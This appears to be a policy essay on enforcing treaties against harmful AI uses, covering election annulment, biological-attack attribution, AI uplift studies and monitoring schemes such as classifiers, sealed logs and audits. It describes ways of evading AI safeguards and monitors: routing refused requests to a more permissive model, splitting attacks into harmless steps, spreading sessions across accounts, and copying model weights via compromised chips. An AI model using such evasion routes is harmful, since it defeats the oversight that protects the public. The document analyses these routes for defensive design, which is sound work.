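If an influence campaign is exposed only after people have voted, a court may be able to cancel the election. Romania's Constitutional Court did this on 6 December 2024, 12 days after the first round of a presidential election and two days before the second. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled in single figures for most of the campaign, had come first with about 23% and had declared no campaign spending. Intelligence files that the president released on 4 December described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote.

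The court found that undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI had broken electoral law and given one candidate an unfair advantage. It did not have to prove who ran the accounts. Annulment can therefore be faster than punishment, because it depends more on what happened to the election than on who was responsible. But uncertainty about the culprit damaged the decision's credibility. Weeks later, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's rivals, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping him. Prosecutors did not set out a fuller case for Russian involvement until September 2025.

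Proving that an operation changed the result is harder. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential run-off in July 2016 because officials had mishandled almost 78,000 postal votes, more than twice the winning margin of about 31,000. The court found no evidence of manipulation, but it could count the affected ballots, which nobody can do for votes changed by a TikTok campaign. In January 2025, after the Romanian decision, the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, concluded that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely solely on classified intelligence, because the public can't check it.

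Annulment also has serious drawbacks. Romania discarded more than nine million votes and chose its president more than five months late. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election in March 2025. Another far-right candidate, George Simion, then won the first round with about 41%, far more than Georgescu had received, before losing the second to Nicușor Dan. The rerun couldn't recreate the election voters would have had without the influence campaign, because the annulment itself had become an issue.

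If courts annulled elections readily, operators could exploit that as well. A state that wanted to keep a candidate out of office could run a conspicuous campaign *for* that candidate and let a court cancel the victory. Requiring strong evidence that the operation affected the result makes this harder, but it would also leave the winner in office after most successful operations.

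## Biological release: harm that spreads before anyone is identified

A country can rerun a disputed election, but it can't recall a contagious disease once people have caught it. Infected people infect others, so the harm keeps growing without any further act by the attacker. If cases double every T days, an outbreak with N₀ cases today will have this many after t days:

N = N₀ × 2^(t ÷ T)

An outbreak of 100 cases that doubles every three days will reach about 100,000 cases in 30 days if nobody takes countermeasures.

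| Days after the 100th case | Cases, doubling every 3 days | Cases, doubling every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 500 | 200 |
| 14 | About 2,500 | 400 |
| 30 | About 102,000 | About 1,950 |
| 60 | About 105 million | About 38,000 |

Early estimates of COVID-19's doubling time in Wuhan ranged from under three days to about a week, so both columns are realistic for the first weeks. No outbreak grows this fast for long, because people become immune or stay at home. At a three-day doubling time, cases would otherwise outnumber the world's population in less than three months. Still, governments took a median of seven months to name the culprit in the nine cyber operations discussed earlier.

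Countermeasures do far more than attribution to limit the harm. Suppose that after 15 days, when there are 3,200 cases, closures and testing lengthen the doubling time from three days to ten. By day 30 there would be about 9,000 cases instead of 102,000. Health officials can take these measures without knowing who released the pathogen, as long as they know what it is and how it spreads.

### Noticing an outbreak and judging it deliberate

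An outbreak can grow unnoticed for days or weeks, because people may feel well at first and then have symptoms that look like flu. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, note that the 2022 US biodefence strategy aimed to characterise a biological threat within a week of obtaining a suitable sample. If cases double every three days, they multiply fivefold in that week, on top of any growth before the sample was obtained. Genetic sequencing of wastewater could reveal an unfamiliar pathogen sooner, but the US does not yet have a nationwide system for this. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, although a court ordered it to restore some of the money.

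Next, investigators must decide whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Nearly all outbreaks are natural, so even a good test will raise many false alarms. Suppose one unusual outbreak in 1,000 is deliberate, and a test flags 90% of deliberate outbreaks and 1% of natural ones. By Bayes' rule, a flagged outbreak has only about an 8% chance of being deliberate. Investigators would need much more evidence before a treaty's parties could punish anyone.

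The investigation also competes with the medical response. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that police want to preserve scarce samples as evidence, while health officials want to share them widely to develop treatments.

### When the disease does not spread

A toxin or a non-contagious disease harms only the people the release reaches, which limits the harm from the start. In the American anthrax letter attacks of 2001, for example, nobody caught the disease from a patient. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that at least 22 people fell ill and five died, the last on 21 November, about two months after the first letters.

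Even limited harm can be serious. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one mail centre stayed closed for more than three years. A larger release over a city could kill many more.

Fast attribution could still have prevented some of this harm, because the attacker mailed letters twice. The first letters were postmarked 18 September, and doctors saw the first clear sign of anthrax on 3 October. The attacker posted the letters to two senators between 6 and 9 October, after officials had announced the first case. An arrest on 5 October would have stopped that second mailing. When the agent is contagious, an arrest can prevent further releases but not the spread of the first.

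### Four investigations

| Outbreak | Harm | Cause established | Source named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax in Sverdlovsk, 1979 | At least 66 dead | Officially in 1992 | 1992, a Soviet military laboratory |
| Salmonella in Oregon, 1984 | 751 ill, none dead | About a year later | About a year later, members of a religious commune |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 22 ill, 5 of whom died | Within weeks | 2008, Bruce Ivins |
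| COVID-19, from 2019 | Millions dead | Still disputed | Nobody |

In Oregon, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella to test a plan for keeping opponents from voting in a county election. Health officials blamed the outbreak on poor hygiene among food handlers. A congressman accused the group in February 1985 but couldn't prove it. That September the guru publicly accused his own aides, and investigators then found the same strain in the commune's laboratory.

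In 1979, anthrax escaped by accident from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk that was working on weapons a treaty had already banned. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States voiced suspicion within a year, but Moscow admitted the military's role only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say attribution took nearly twenty years, which is hard to reconcile with an admission thirteen years after the leak.

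The anthrax letters were obviously deliberate, but their wording was misleading. They praised Allah and bore the date of the September 11 attacks, and investigators at first considered a foreign state or terrorist group. By 2002 the public knew they were investigating Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher who turned out to be innocent. In 2007 new genetic tests traced the spores to a single flask kept by Bruce Ivins at an army research institute. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

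A review by independent scientists supported only part of that conclusion. They agreed that the FBI had identified the right strain but found that the science alone couldn't establish where the mailed anthrax came from (National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011)). The review's vice chair, David Relman, said the evidence supported a link to the flask but didn't prove it (KUNC's *FBI Faulted For Overstating Science In Anthrax Case* (2011)).

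The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed after almost seven years. American intelligence agencies agree that nobody developed the virus as a weapon, but they disagree about whether it reached people from an animal or through a laboratory accident. China withheld most of the early data and samples that investigators wanted.

The anthrax letters case is the only one in which investigators found the source mainly through laboratory science. The Oregon investigation depended on an insider's accusation, and the Soviet admission depended on a change of government. Attackers can't rule out being exposed by similar luck, but it is too unreliable to base a treaty on.

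### Who may investigate

There is no biological equivalent of the OPCW's team. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia filed such a complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States had funded military biological work in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its proposal for an inquiry. Global Issues' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* (2022) quotes a UN official as saying the convention gives no guidance on what kind of investigation the Council may start.

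The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack without the Security Council. Under a mechanism the General Assembly set up in 1987, any member state can report an alleged attack, and the Secretary-General can then send experts to establish the facts, as UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* explains. No Secretary-General has yet used it for a biological attack. *Investigations of Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (2025) reports that a full-scale field exercise found the mechanism well placed to investigate suspicious outbreaks, though it could be improved.

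A real investigation would probably be harder than the exercise. The Stimson Center's *Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations in Non-Permissive Environments* (2026) advises planners to assume that investigators will lack secure access and won't know whether the outbreak is natural. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also note that the mechanism suits events that look deliberate from the start, but an attacker would want the outbreak to look natural. The World Health Organization studies outbreaks of unknown origin, but it can't force a government to share samples.

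### Reading a laboratory's habits in DNA

An engineered pathogen's DNA may hold clues to who made it. Genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in several ways, and their choices reflect their training, habits and resources. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* calls the combination of these choices a "methodological signature".

Researchers have trained software to recognise these signatures, mostly in plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The software takes a plasmid's DNA sequence, often with basic facts such as the species the plasmid is meant for. It scores each laboratory in its training data and ranks them from most to least likely to be the source.

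Tools for tracing engineered DNA to the laboratory that made it have quickly become more accurate. *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (Nielsen and Voigt, 2018) describes a program that ranked the right laboratory first 48% of the time. *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) reports 70% accuracy with more than 1,300 laboratories to choose from, where a random guess would be right less than 0.1% of the time. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in 2022) found that the leading entries in a public competition beat earlier models by ten percentage points. The best system was right 81.9% of the time, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI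 forensics* (2025). A newer model, PlasmidGPT, was trained on more than 153,000 plasmids and can also help design new ones.

These figures come from tests in which the correct answer was always a laboratory the software had been trained to recognize. High-security laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are mostly missing from the public data, and secret ones are missing by definition. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attacker's laboratory is in the data. If the software always names a laboratory, it will be right about 41% of the time and will name an innocent one the other 59%. It would probably be even less accurate on a virus or bacterium, because it was trained on plasmids.

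Some of this research deals with such errors. Alley and colleagues calibrated their model so that its confidence matches how often it is right, which lets investigators combine its answer with other evidence by Bayes' rule. Crook and colleagues tested how confidently models could rule laboratories *out*, which would help a wrongly accused state. *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that identifies the pieces of DNA behind its answer, so that outsiders can check them. For secret laboratories, the Bulletin suggests predicting the country rather than the laboratory, since neighbouring laboratories probably share methods. In an early test, this approach was over 75% accurate across 33 countries.

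Even correctly tracing a pathogen to a laboratory doesn't necessarily identify the culprit. Someone may have stolen a sample, copied a published design or planted a false signature, or an employee may have acted without orders. If the Justice Department is right about Ivins, the anthrax came from an American army laboratory, but the government hadn't ordered the attack. A foreign government that knew only where the anthrax came from might have accused Washington of attacking its own citizens.

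The software also has nothing to analyze if the attacker doesn't engineer the pathogen or uses an engineering method that leaves no trace. The Oregon salmonella and the mailed anthrax were both existing strains. Investigators traced them by comparing samples, which works only if they can find the original stock.

### Proving that AI helped

Punishing someone for using AI to make a biological weapon also requires proof that they used AI. A chatbot's advice about a laboratory procedure leaves no mark on the pathogen, so investigators would have to look for evidence in the provider's records or on computers and phones seized from the suspects.

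A pathogen designed with specialised biological software might be a partial exception. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify AI-engineered pathogens, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Even if that claim is true, the result would not reveal who used the design software.

Provider records can expose suspicious work long before any release. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of biological research that it had interrupted, including work on making bird flu spread between mammals (Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*). One researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. In another case, users reached Claude through an intermediary that passed any refused request to a more permissive model, so no single provider would hold the full record. The intermediary's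 operator returned under new identities after Anthropic banned the accounts.

The researchers' intent was unclear from the records, because work on a vaccine can look much like work on a weapon. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* notes that Anthropic found no concrete instance of outright malicious use and withheld the researchers' names partly to protect them. This level of suspicion is enough for a provider to close an account but would hardly justify punishing a state under a treaty.

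After an attack, the parties may not need to prove that AI was involved. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons however they are made, so the parties can punish the release itself. Proof of AI use matters more for penalising a provider that ignored its duties, or for acting before a release.

### How much AI helps

The best experiment on this question found that AI gave novices little benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. About 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

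Those percentages represent only four and five people, so the trial can't rule out a modest effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the data suggest with some confidence that AI had no large effect, but that measuring the exact effect would take a larger sample. The models were from mid-2025, and a later analysis of the participants' conversations, which Homeland Security Newswire summarises, found that they often gave wrong advice. Better models may make fewer such mistakes, though they can't supply the hands-on skill that beginners lack.

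AI companies have been more cautious than the trial result might suggest. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each began applying stricter safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though neither company said it had proof. In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimated that Claude had given only limited help, partly because its filters had kept the researcher on weaker models.

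Experts may gain more from AI than novices do. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. As of October 2026, there was no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

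### Does the threat of punishment restrain anyone?

Governments have relied heavily on the threat of punishment. Bidwell and Bhatt, in *Use of Attribution and Forensic Science in Addressing Biological Weapon Threats*, describe deterrence through attribution as the main American policy tool against biological weapons. The possible penalties are severe. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* (2024) notes that the United States, Britain, France and Russia all reserve the right to answer a non-nuclear strategic attack with nuclear weapons.

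A state that releases a contagious disease also risks infecting its own people, whether or not anyone identifies the source. In the grid example, deterring an attack worth 10 with a 9% chance of punishment required a penalty of about 111, ignoring delay. If the attacking government expects to lose 8 from the disease spreading at home, its net gain is only 2, and a penalty of about 22 is enough. If it expects to lose more than 10, that loss alone is enough to deter it. A toxin or a non-contagious disease doesn't carry this risk, and the risk deters less if a government believes it can protect its own population.

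The Soviet Union secretly built a large arsenal of biological weapons after signing the treaty banning them, but there is no confirmed case of it using them against another country. This is consistent with fear of retaliation and infection preventing use, though the weapons' unreliability in battle may also explain it. The same history suggests that punishment does little to prevent preparation. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing such weapons. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) point out in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* that a state can hide this work inside legitimate science. A ban on AI assistance would apply mainly to preparation, where the threat of later punishment has the weakest record.

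The threat of a penalty gives a government a reason to conceal a laboratory leak, just as it does with stolen nuclear material. Soviet officials concealed the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. Anthrax didn't spread from person to person there, but if cases of a contagious disease double every three days, they multiply by about 25 during two weeks of concealment. An agreement could reduce this danger by promising a much lighter penalty to a state that reports its own accident at once.

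Small groups are harder to deter than states. The Oregon attackers had reason to fear prison but apparently expected to avoid it, and for a year they did. A group that welcomes mass death would fear neither retaliation nor infection. Faster identification would not solve this problem either. If investigators named such a group within five days, as quickly as the FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft, cases of a disease that doubled every three days would already have more than tripled.

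## What monitoring during use adds, and how the two can be combined

If a group would attack whatever the penalty, or can do most of its harm before anyone names it, the remaining protection is to stop the attempt. Real-time monitoring can do this at several points, but each method has gaps:

| Method | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' classifiers (software that scores requests and answers for signs of prohibited use) | A request or session, within seconds | Attacks split into harmless-looking steps |
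| Providers' account checks | Banned users who return, and linked groups of accounts | Stolen accounts and convincing false identities |
| Records of companies that rent out AI chips | A customer's whole operation, once somebody reports it | What the customer runs, if the company can't see inside the rented machines |
| Treaty inspection of either kind of company | Careless monitoring, and exemptions for the home government | Undeclared machines |

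None of these methods covers a model that an operator runs privately. To avoid losing track of copies, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) inside a secure data centre and monitoring that centre closely. This doesn't work for models that anyone can already download.

### A hundred thousand false alarms

Prohibited uses are hard to find because they are rare. Suppose providers handle 100 million sessions a day, of which 10 are prohibited, and their classifiers wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent sessions. The classifiers would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. Even if they caught all 10 violations, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. If each alarm took five minutes to review, reviewing them all would require more than 1,000 people working full time.

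An alarm this weak isn't enough evidence to punish anyone, but it may be enough to refuse a request. If each mistaken refusal costs a user $10 in lost time, refusing every flagged session costs $1 million a day, or $100,000 for each violation stopped. A blackout can easily cost more than that. But an operator who is refused may rephrase the request.

Combining flags from the same account makes them more reliable. Suppose the 100 million sessions come from 10 million accounts with ten sessions each, and reviewers look only at accounts with at least three flags in a day. If the classifier's errors are independent, only about one innocent account a day will reach three flags. If an operator runs all ten prohibited sessions from one account, reviewers will catch that account about 95% of the time, even if the classifier recognises only half of those sessions.

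In practice the errors won't be independent, because a legitimate security tester may trigger the classifier every day. Providers could register such testers in advance. An operator could also avoid reaching three flags on any account by spreading the ten sessions over ten accounts, so providers would still need account checks to link the accounts.

### What inspectors would learn

States may reject monitoring even if it works. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but that the same access can reveal how to attack the inspected state. If any access sufficient to detect cheating would also leave that state too vulnerable, the two sides can't agree.

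In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches it. If the time between decisions is short enough to ignore discounting, the promise holds without inspections when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λB − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. B is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and k is the cost of the effort. S is the two states' combined gain from the agreement, which limits how much the watching state can offer for compliance.

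If λ is 10%, B is 50, k is 1 and S is 10, the promise holds only when τ is at least one third. If spies and satellites give only a 20% chance of detection, the watching state will want inspections. But if inspectors would also learn enough to plan an attack, the other state will keep them out.

Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections.

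A provider's records could reveal far more than a count of warships would, because they may contain companies' source code, patients' details and questions from the provider's own government. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this can lead to a vicious circle, in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, and the other side then has doubts and demands more access. Better AI analysis may not help, because it can also extract more secrets from the same data.

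### Checking without reading

One technical reply is to have a machine compare what the chips did with what their owner declared, and to tell inspectors only whether the two match. Baker and colleagues include this approach among six *layers* of verification. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers could sabotage them, and older chips may need replacing |
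| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices examine data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | A small, loyal group may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
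| National intelligence | States use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Daley would also let the inspected state check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. He calls this *filterability* and says it is still conjecture whether monitoring of AI chips could achieve it against a hostile state.

These layers suit limits on AI development better than bans on particular uses. Baker and colleagues designed them for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, whereas an attack on a power grid might need only a few chips for a few hours. Sensors could miss such an attack, and it might involve so few people that none would report it. Baker and colleagues think only the chips' own security features and the network taps might cover such small uses. But Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker who compromises even a few chips could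 break rules on AI use, and that one compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the monitored system.

Much of the technology also doesn't exist yet. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most verification methods needed years of research. A year later, Baker and colleagues expected that violators could get around the hardware layers until researchers made substantial progress.

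### How early is early enough?

Nuclear inspectors have a definition of "early enough" that an AI agreement could adapt. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* quotes its objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount from which it can't rule out the manufacture of a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It also estimates the *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb if it had already prepared everything else:

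| Material diverted | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Unused compounds and mixtures containing them | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rule that the time taken to detect a diversion of nuclear material should roughly match the time needed to turn that material into weapon components. Inspectors must therefore check plutonium metal much more often than low-enriched uranium. The rule allows more time in states where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported wide disagreement, even among specialists, about how timely detection needs to be.

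For a ban on AI uses, the equivalent standard is that detection must come before most of the harm is done. Somebody must also have time to act on it, so the full condition is

detection time + response time < time until most of the harm is done

The IAEA's rule leaves little time for a response. Baker and colleagues note that the agency mainly refers apparent violations to states through the UN Security Council, which might have only days to act. An AI agreement could let the provider close the account before reporting the violation.

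| Prohibited use | Time until most of the harm | Check that might come in time |
|---|---|---|
| Moving stolen money | Minutes | Automatic refusal |
| Cutting off a power grid | Hours | Automatic refusal, or human review within an hour or two |
| Spreading a fake video before an election | About a day | Review on the same day |
| Copying files from many organisations | Days to months | Daily or weekly review |
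| Helping to make a pathogen | None until release, perhaps months later | Review over several weeks |

AI assistance with making a pathogen comes well before the pathogen is released, so monitors may have more time to stop a biological attack than a computer intrusion.

The nuclear comparison has limits. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and experts from any country can repeat the measurement, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes before they appear. AI also has no equivalent of a significant quantity, because a single session may be enough for an attack. However, the IAEA looks for *protracted diversion* too, in which a state removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. AI monitors could similarly keep running totals to catch an operator who splits up an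 attack.

The time available to detect a violation can shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries. In one illustrative case, the country that is behind could catch up in 12 months if it started cheating when the pause began. If it started two years later, it would need only 5.7 months, because its stock of chips would have kept growing. Monitoring must therefore become more intensive to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months it costs more than one of the countries gains from cooperating. Halving the cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months. An agreement on AI uses would also need to revise its detection times as attacks become faster.

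### Sealed logs

The *sealed log* suggested earlier would make a provider's records of accounts, requests and the model's actions available after an attack, without letting inspectors watch every session. The log would stay encrypted, and the treaty could divide the key among the provider's government, the victim's government and a neutral expert, so that any two could open it. They would open only entries that matched evidence from the attack, such as the addresses of the victim's machines, because otherwise a state could stage an incident to read a rival's secrets.

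A sealed log could make attribution more reliable, besides cutting forensic work from months to days. If it raised the chance of correct attribution in the earlier grid example from 0.6 to 0.9, the penalty needed to deter the attack would fall from 148 to about 99.

The IAEA lists falsified records among the ways to conceal a diversion of nuclear material, and AI providers could similarly leave sessions out of a log. Inspectors could look for missing sessions by comparing the log with the total work the chips did. But a 1% error in measuring the work of 10,000 chips could hide the work of 100 chips, far more than an attack might need.

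### Delayed audits

Some violations, especially espionage, may never cause an incident that would lead anyone to open a sealed log. Independent auditors could therefore examine a random sample of each provider's logs after, say, 90 days, when some of the information would be less sensitive. They would report suspected violations to the treaty body and keep everything else confidential.

Auditors who sampled 1% of sessions would have an 87% chance of drawing at least one from an operation with 200 sessions, though they would still have to recognise it. If spies ran an operation like SolarWinds through a rented model, an audit might reveal it within three or four months instead of 15, so investigators could start looking for the culprit sooner. If attackers used a model to cause a blackout, the audit would come far too late to prevent it.

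A dishonest provider might replace incriminating entries with harmless ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which the verifier re-runs part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results don't match the log, something is wrong. The check can expose invented sessions but not ones left out of the log. AI models can give different answers to the same request, so the provider would have to control that randomness for the results to be comparable.

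### Monitoring by providers, with outside checks

Providers could also monitor their own users while outsiders tested how well they did it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advocates a similar third-party assessment of companies' safety and security practices. Each provider would record its alarms, how it responded and how quickly. Treaty inspectors could read those records but not ordinary users' sessions.

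The inspectors would also test the provider by harmlessly imitating violations through ordinary-looking accounts. If the provider stopped 90 of 100 tests, its true success rate against similar attempts would probably be between 82% and 95%.

Providers have taken days to months to identify past operations, so this arrangement would reliably speed up attribution only if combined with the reporting deadline suggested earlier. Daley warns that if a monitoring system detects a prohibited training run only after the model has been trained and copied, it provides "information, not a warning". The same applies when a provider reports an intrusion after the damage is done.

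Providers could cheat by recognising the tests and treating them more strictly than real requests, though Baker and colleagues think the tests may be hard to recognise. A provider might also exempt its own government from monitoring. Tests from outside accounts wouldn't reveal this, so inspectors would have to depend on whistleblowers or intelligence.

### Limits on the most dangerous capabilities

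A provider can reserve some capabilities, such as breaking into industrial control systems, for customers it has vetted. It would record each customer's identity and stated purpose, and treaty investigators could see the list after an incident. If only 500 organisations had access, investigators would start with 500 possible sources instead of millions. Monitoring would also produce fewer false alarms. If those customers ran 100,000 sessions a day, an error rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms a day, which a small team could review.

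*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Hickey's proposal to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, so that inspectors can check them. Offering the restricted capabilities only in a separate version of the model would help.

An attacker could get around limits on access by stealing a vetted customer's account, recruiting one of the customer's employees or copying the model itself. These limits also stop working once anyone can download a model with the same capabilities, so they may provide only temporary protection.

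### Why rules can strengthen liability

The treaty's drafters must also decide how much monitoring to require from providers and how much to leave to the threat of liability. Shavell favoured using both because some injurers escape suit or can't pay. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, add that companies often don't know how much care a court will expect.

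An earlier working paper with the same title, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), sets out the model. Under a negligence rule, a company chooses its level of care, *x*, to minimise

C(x) + A(x)R(x)

C is the cost of care, A is the expected harm from accidents, and R is the chance that a court would find the company's care inadequate. A company that is slightly unsure of the legal standard takes extra care to avoid liability, but one that is very unsure may take too little, because more care barely reduces its chance of being found negligent.

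Suppose a provider can choose light, medium or heavy monitoring:

| Monitoring | Cost | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Chance of liability | Provider's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 60 | 70 | 40% | 34 |
| Medium | 25 | 30 | 55 | 35% | 35.5 |
| Heavy | 50 | 20 | 70 | 30% | 56 |

Medium monitoring is best for society, but light monitoring is slightly cheaper for the provider. If the treaty makes light monitoring the legal minimum, courts in the model always expect more than that minimum. The chance of liability rises to 100% for light monitoring, 87.5% for medium and 75% for heavy, and the provider's expected costs become 70, about 51 and 65, respectively. The provider therefore chooses medium monitoring, even though the rule requires only light. This is why Kolstad and colleagues recommend a lower minimum when liability also applies than when the rule applies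 alone.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needs a mild extra assumption. D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, show that combining rules and liability may also be best when money can't fully compensate victims, as with death or serious injury. But a minimum rule does harm if fear of liability has already made providers too cautious.

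### A test for treaty drafters

A drafter can ask five questions about each prohibited use. They are in this order because some harms are too serious to risk even once, however likely punishment is.

1. Could the victim repair the harm from one violation, or at least tolerate it? If not, the treaty needs checks that can stop the violation, with punishment as a backup.
2. How does the harm timeline compare with the delay in detecting and responding? If most of the harm comes within minutes, only automatic refusal or limits on access will be fast enough. If it builds up over weeks, people can review suspicious accounts. For harm that the victim can repair, punishment can come later, as long as it outweighs everything the violator has gained by then.
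3. Does the violator need to act repeatedly? If so, the treaty should treat a campaign as one violation and use sealed logs or audits to connect the incidents. If a single success could leave the victim unable to respond, the treaty can't rely on later punishment.
4. Can a penalty reach the operator and cost it more than it gains? If not, the drafter should look for a sponsor or provider that could have prevented the violation. If there is none, the treaty has to make the violation harder to carry out.
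5. Will anyone have records of the use? If a provider will, the treaty should say how long it must keep them, who may open them and how soon it must report a violation. If operators can run the model privately, the treaty has to rely on the victim's own defences and on intelligence work.
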